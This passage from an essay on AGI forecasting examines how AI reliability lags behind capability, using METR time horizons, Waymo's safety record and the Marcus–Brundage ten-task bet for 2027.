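Lifland and colleagues' main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Their most aggressive model in August had given less than a 4% chance of that speedup by November. METR's estimate covers only one company, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true overall figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The group's various methods give arrival dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher between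 February 2027 and mid-2028.

These dates don't contradict Metaculus's 2030. A system could replace every researcher at Anthropic and still be unable to assemble a model car.

### From 50% to 99%

AI Futures Project's earlier forecasts relied on METR's time horizons. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) used the 80% horizon to predict when AI could replace a company's programmers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that it is unclear how long a horizon would be enough, or whether any finite horizon would be.

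Time horizons can still give a rough idea of how far dependability lags behind ability. If an agent runs a constant risk of failure, its chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h), where h is its 50% horizon. The 99% horizon is the length at which that chance is 0.99:

t = h × log₂(1/0.99) ≈ h/69

If all horizons grow at the same rate, the 99% horizon will reach the present 50% horizon after log₂ 69, or about 6.1, doublings. At METR's doubling time of about four months, that would take about 24 months. So if today's best model completes half of the tasks of a given length, a model two years from now should complete 99% of them. Reaching 99.9% would take another 3.3 doublings, or 13 months.

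Recent models don't fit constant risk well, though, because their 50% horizons are 4 to 10 times as long as their 80% horizons, not 3.1 times. METR's own curve allows for this. On that curve, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) fall by the same factor each time a task doubles in length. An 80% success rate means odds of 4, and 99% means odds of 99, which is 4 to the power of 3.3. So if the 50% horizon is r times the 80% horizon, it is r^3.3 times the 99% horizon:

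| Assumption | 50% horizon divided by 99% horizon | Doublings | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 69 | 6.1 | 24 |
| METR's curve, r = 4 | 99 | 6.6 | 27 |
| METR's curve, r = 6 | 380 | 8.6 | 34 |
| METR's curve, r = 10 | 2,060 | 11.0 | 44 |

Claude Mythos Preview has a 50% horizon of 17.4 hours. Its 99% horizon would be 15 minutes under constant risk, or about three and a half minutes on METR's curve. These figures are only illustrations because they extend the curve well beyond what METR reports.

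The lag would be shorter if progress kept accelerating. For example, if each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, 6.1 doublings would take 19 months. The 99% horizon could also grow faster than the 50% one if agents got better at noticing their mistakes. The lag would be longer if progress slowed, or if a system kept failing at certain kinds of tasks, however short.

Basic errors are often of that last kind. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours. If its risk of failure were constant throughout a task, it should fail at a task that takes a person ten seconds about once in 6,000 attempts. Yet on questions like the car wash one, it recommended the more laborious action in 18% of the cases where that was pointless. METR tests software work, where a model may well be more reliable than on errands. The two-year estimate therefore applies to software, and one can't use it to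 predict when a model will stop making everyday mistakes.

### What happened with self-driving cars

In 2010 Google's experimental cars completed ten difficult 100-mile routes in California without their safety drivers taking over. The project later became the company Waymo, which opened a service without safety drivers to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2020, ten years after that demonstration.

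Part of the reason is that self-driving cars improved more slowly than METR's horizons have. Google reported 341 occasions between September 2014 and November 2015 when its cars in California gave up control or a driver had to take over, about one every 1,240 miles. In 2020 Waymo reported 21, about one every 30,000 miles. The distance between these events doubled roughly every 13 months, though companies had some discretion over which ones to report. If it had doubled every four months, METR's rate, the ten-year wait might have been about three years.

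Waymo's service has since become dependable by one important standard, the rate of crashes that cause serious injuries. In 2025 the company's researchers reported 85% fewer of these crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver than they would expect from people driving the same distance in the same cities. That was too few miles to compare deaths, since about one person dies for every 80 million miles driven in the United States.

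The cars still made mistakes that a good driver wouldn't. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars had passed stopped school buses. Later that month a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out, and some Waymo cars stopped and blocked the road. The cars had been sending requests for remote staff to confirm what to do, and too many requests came in at once. Because the cars run the same software, the same problem can stop many of them at once, whereas a human driver confused by a dark traffic light holds up only one junction.

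Waymo seems to meet the requirement if it means making serious errors no more often than people do, but not if it means making no errors of a kind people don't make.

The comparison with AGI has limits in both directions. Nobody can undo a crash, but a programmer can throw away bad code, so AI should become useful in many jobs long before it is as dependable as a Waymo. On the other hand, Waymo chose the cities where its cars drive and mapped them in detail. A company can restrict an AI agent to refunds or spreadsheets in the same way, but it can't then cite the agent's record as evidence of *general* intelligence.

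### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

On 30 December 2024 Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. As Marcus and Brundage explain in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by then:

| Task | What it says about mistakes |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film and summarise it | Nothing made up |
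| Answer questions about a new novel | "Reliably" |
| Write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality | No obvious hallucinations |
| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours | |
| Write persuasive legal briefs | No invented cases |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of code for a non-expert | "Reliably", with no bugs |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | |
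| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | |
| Turn published proofs into a form a computer can check | 20 out of 20 papers |

Six of the ten tasks include some kind of dependability condition. Brundage wins the bet if AI can do eight of the ten, so AI would have to meet at least four of those six conditions. It wouldn't have to meet them all, though, since it could fail both the film and novel tasks and Brundage would still win.

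If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. At those odds, someone who cared only about the money would need to be more than 91% confident to take Brundage's side. But both men have promised to donate their own amount whoever wins, so the bet mainly decides who picks the charities.

A panel of judges will decide, and they can count a task nobody has attempted if they think AI could do it with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. The AI can be tailored somewhat to each task, but it can't be a set of ten completely separate systems.

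The judges haven't ruled yet, so there is no official score for December 2026. When GPT-6 Astra launched on 3 September, Marcus replied that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten, and that it would be great to see whether Astra could make progress on them. He complained that enthusiasts had got an early look at the model and sceptics hadn't, though he called his reaction very tentative. When Jensen Huang posted three days later, Marcus replied that the post contained "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

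A score of zero may now be too low. Astra learns ARC-AGI-3's games faster than people do, but those are small grid games without time pressure, and the bet covers almost any video game. AI has also produced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so it can formalise very hard mathematics. But the bet requires 20 successes out of 20, and a system with a 97% chance of handling each paper correctly would have only a 54% chance of getting all 20 right.

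The result of the discovery task depends on how the judges interpret "little or no human involvement". VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes the proof as one of several major results within ten days in November, but says that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

Someone on Brundage's side can point out that the bet is about what is feasible, so a lack of successful attempts doesn't prove much. Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. That seems right, since Marcus and Brundage themselves expect an ordinary adult to manage four of the ten, a score that would lose the bet. A low score might therefore mean that AI makes things up, or only that it can't write a Pulitzer-calibre novel.

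Bets about AI's best work have gone differently. The mathematician Daniel Litt, who had questioned the wording of the proof task, bet separately in 2025 that AI would not write a mathematics paper worthy of a prestigious journal. He had conceded by August 2026, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*. One excellent paper was enough to settle that bet, however many silly ones AI also wrote.

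### Getting close to the Bay Area

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has compared the approach to AGI with driving towards the Bay Area. "The Bay Area" is a precise enough destination for someone setting out from New York, because the roads to San Francisco and San Jose are the same for most of the way. The driver has to choose between the two cities about fifty miles out.

In 2010, it hardly mattered whether a forecaster's definition of AGI allowed basic errors. A forecast of 2050 had decades of uncertainty around it, so a two-year lag between 50% and 99% success would have been negligible. For someone who expects AI to outperform human researchers in 2027, the same lag is longer than the time left until that date.

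People are also more tempted to change a requirement when AI is close to meeting it. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) recalls a colleague saying, within a week of the news of the proof, that AI isn't really creative because no AI has come up with a *question* as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström considers this frantic goalpost-moving. The colleague's point about creativity may be fair, but it would have been more convincing before the proof. A forecast with fixed wording prevents such changes, but the wording sometimes fixes the wrong thing, like the number of SAT exams in the training data.

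### When errors don't hold back research

*On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses basic errors as evidence that AGI will arrive late. One of its examples is that chatbots don't understand that an event in 2025 couldn't have caused one in 2024. It also argues that progress is slow and incremental, but the results of 2026 have made that argument out of date. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis despite such errors.

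Bad attempts do little harm when a computer can check the proof. Much other work is partly like this. Suppose checking a piece of work takes a tenth as long as doing it, and an AI gets it right three times out of four. A person who checks everything and redoes the failures spends 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35 of the usual time, so they can do almost three times as much. If the AI is right 99% of the time, they can do about nine times as much. An employer can therefore reorganise the office around AI before it is dependable.

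The calculation assumes that the person catches every mistake. Dependability would remove the need for checking, which even at 99% still takes a tenth of the old working time and requires someone to be there.

The date that matters therefore depends on who is using the forecast. Lifland and colleagues want AI companies to pause or slow down before they build a Superhuman AI Researcher, because they think the companies aren't on track to make it safe. For them, it would be a mistake to wait until AI stops making common-sense errors, such as giving bad advice about car washes. An election office that wants a chatbot to answer voters without supervision has to wait until it can trust the chatbot with facts such as the registration deadline, and that could be several years after AI transforms mathematics.
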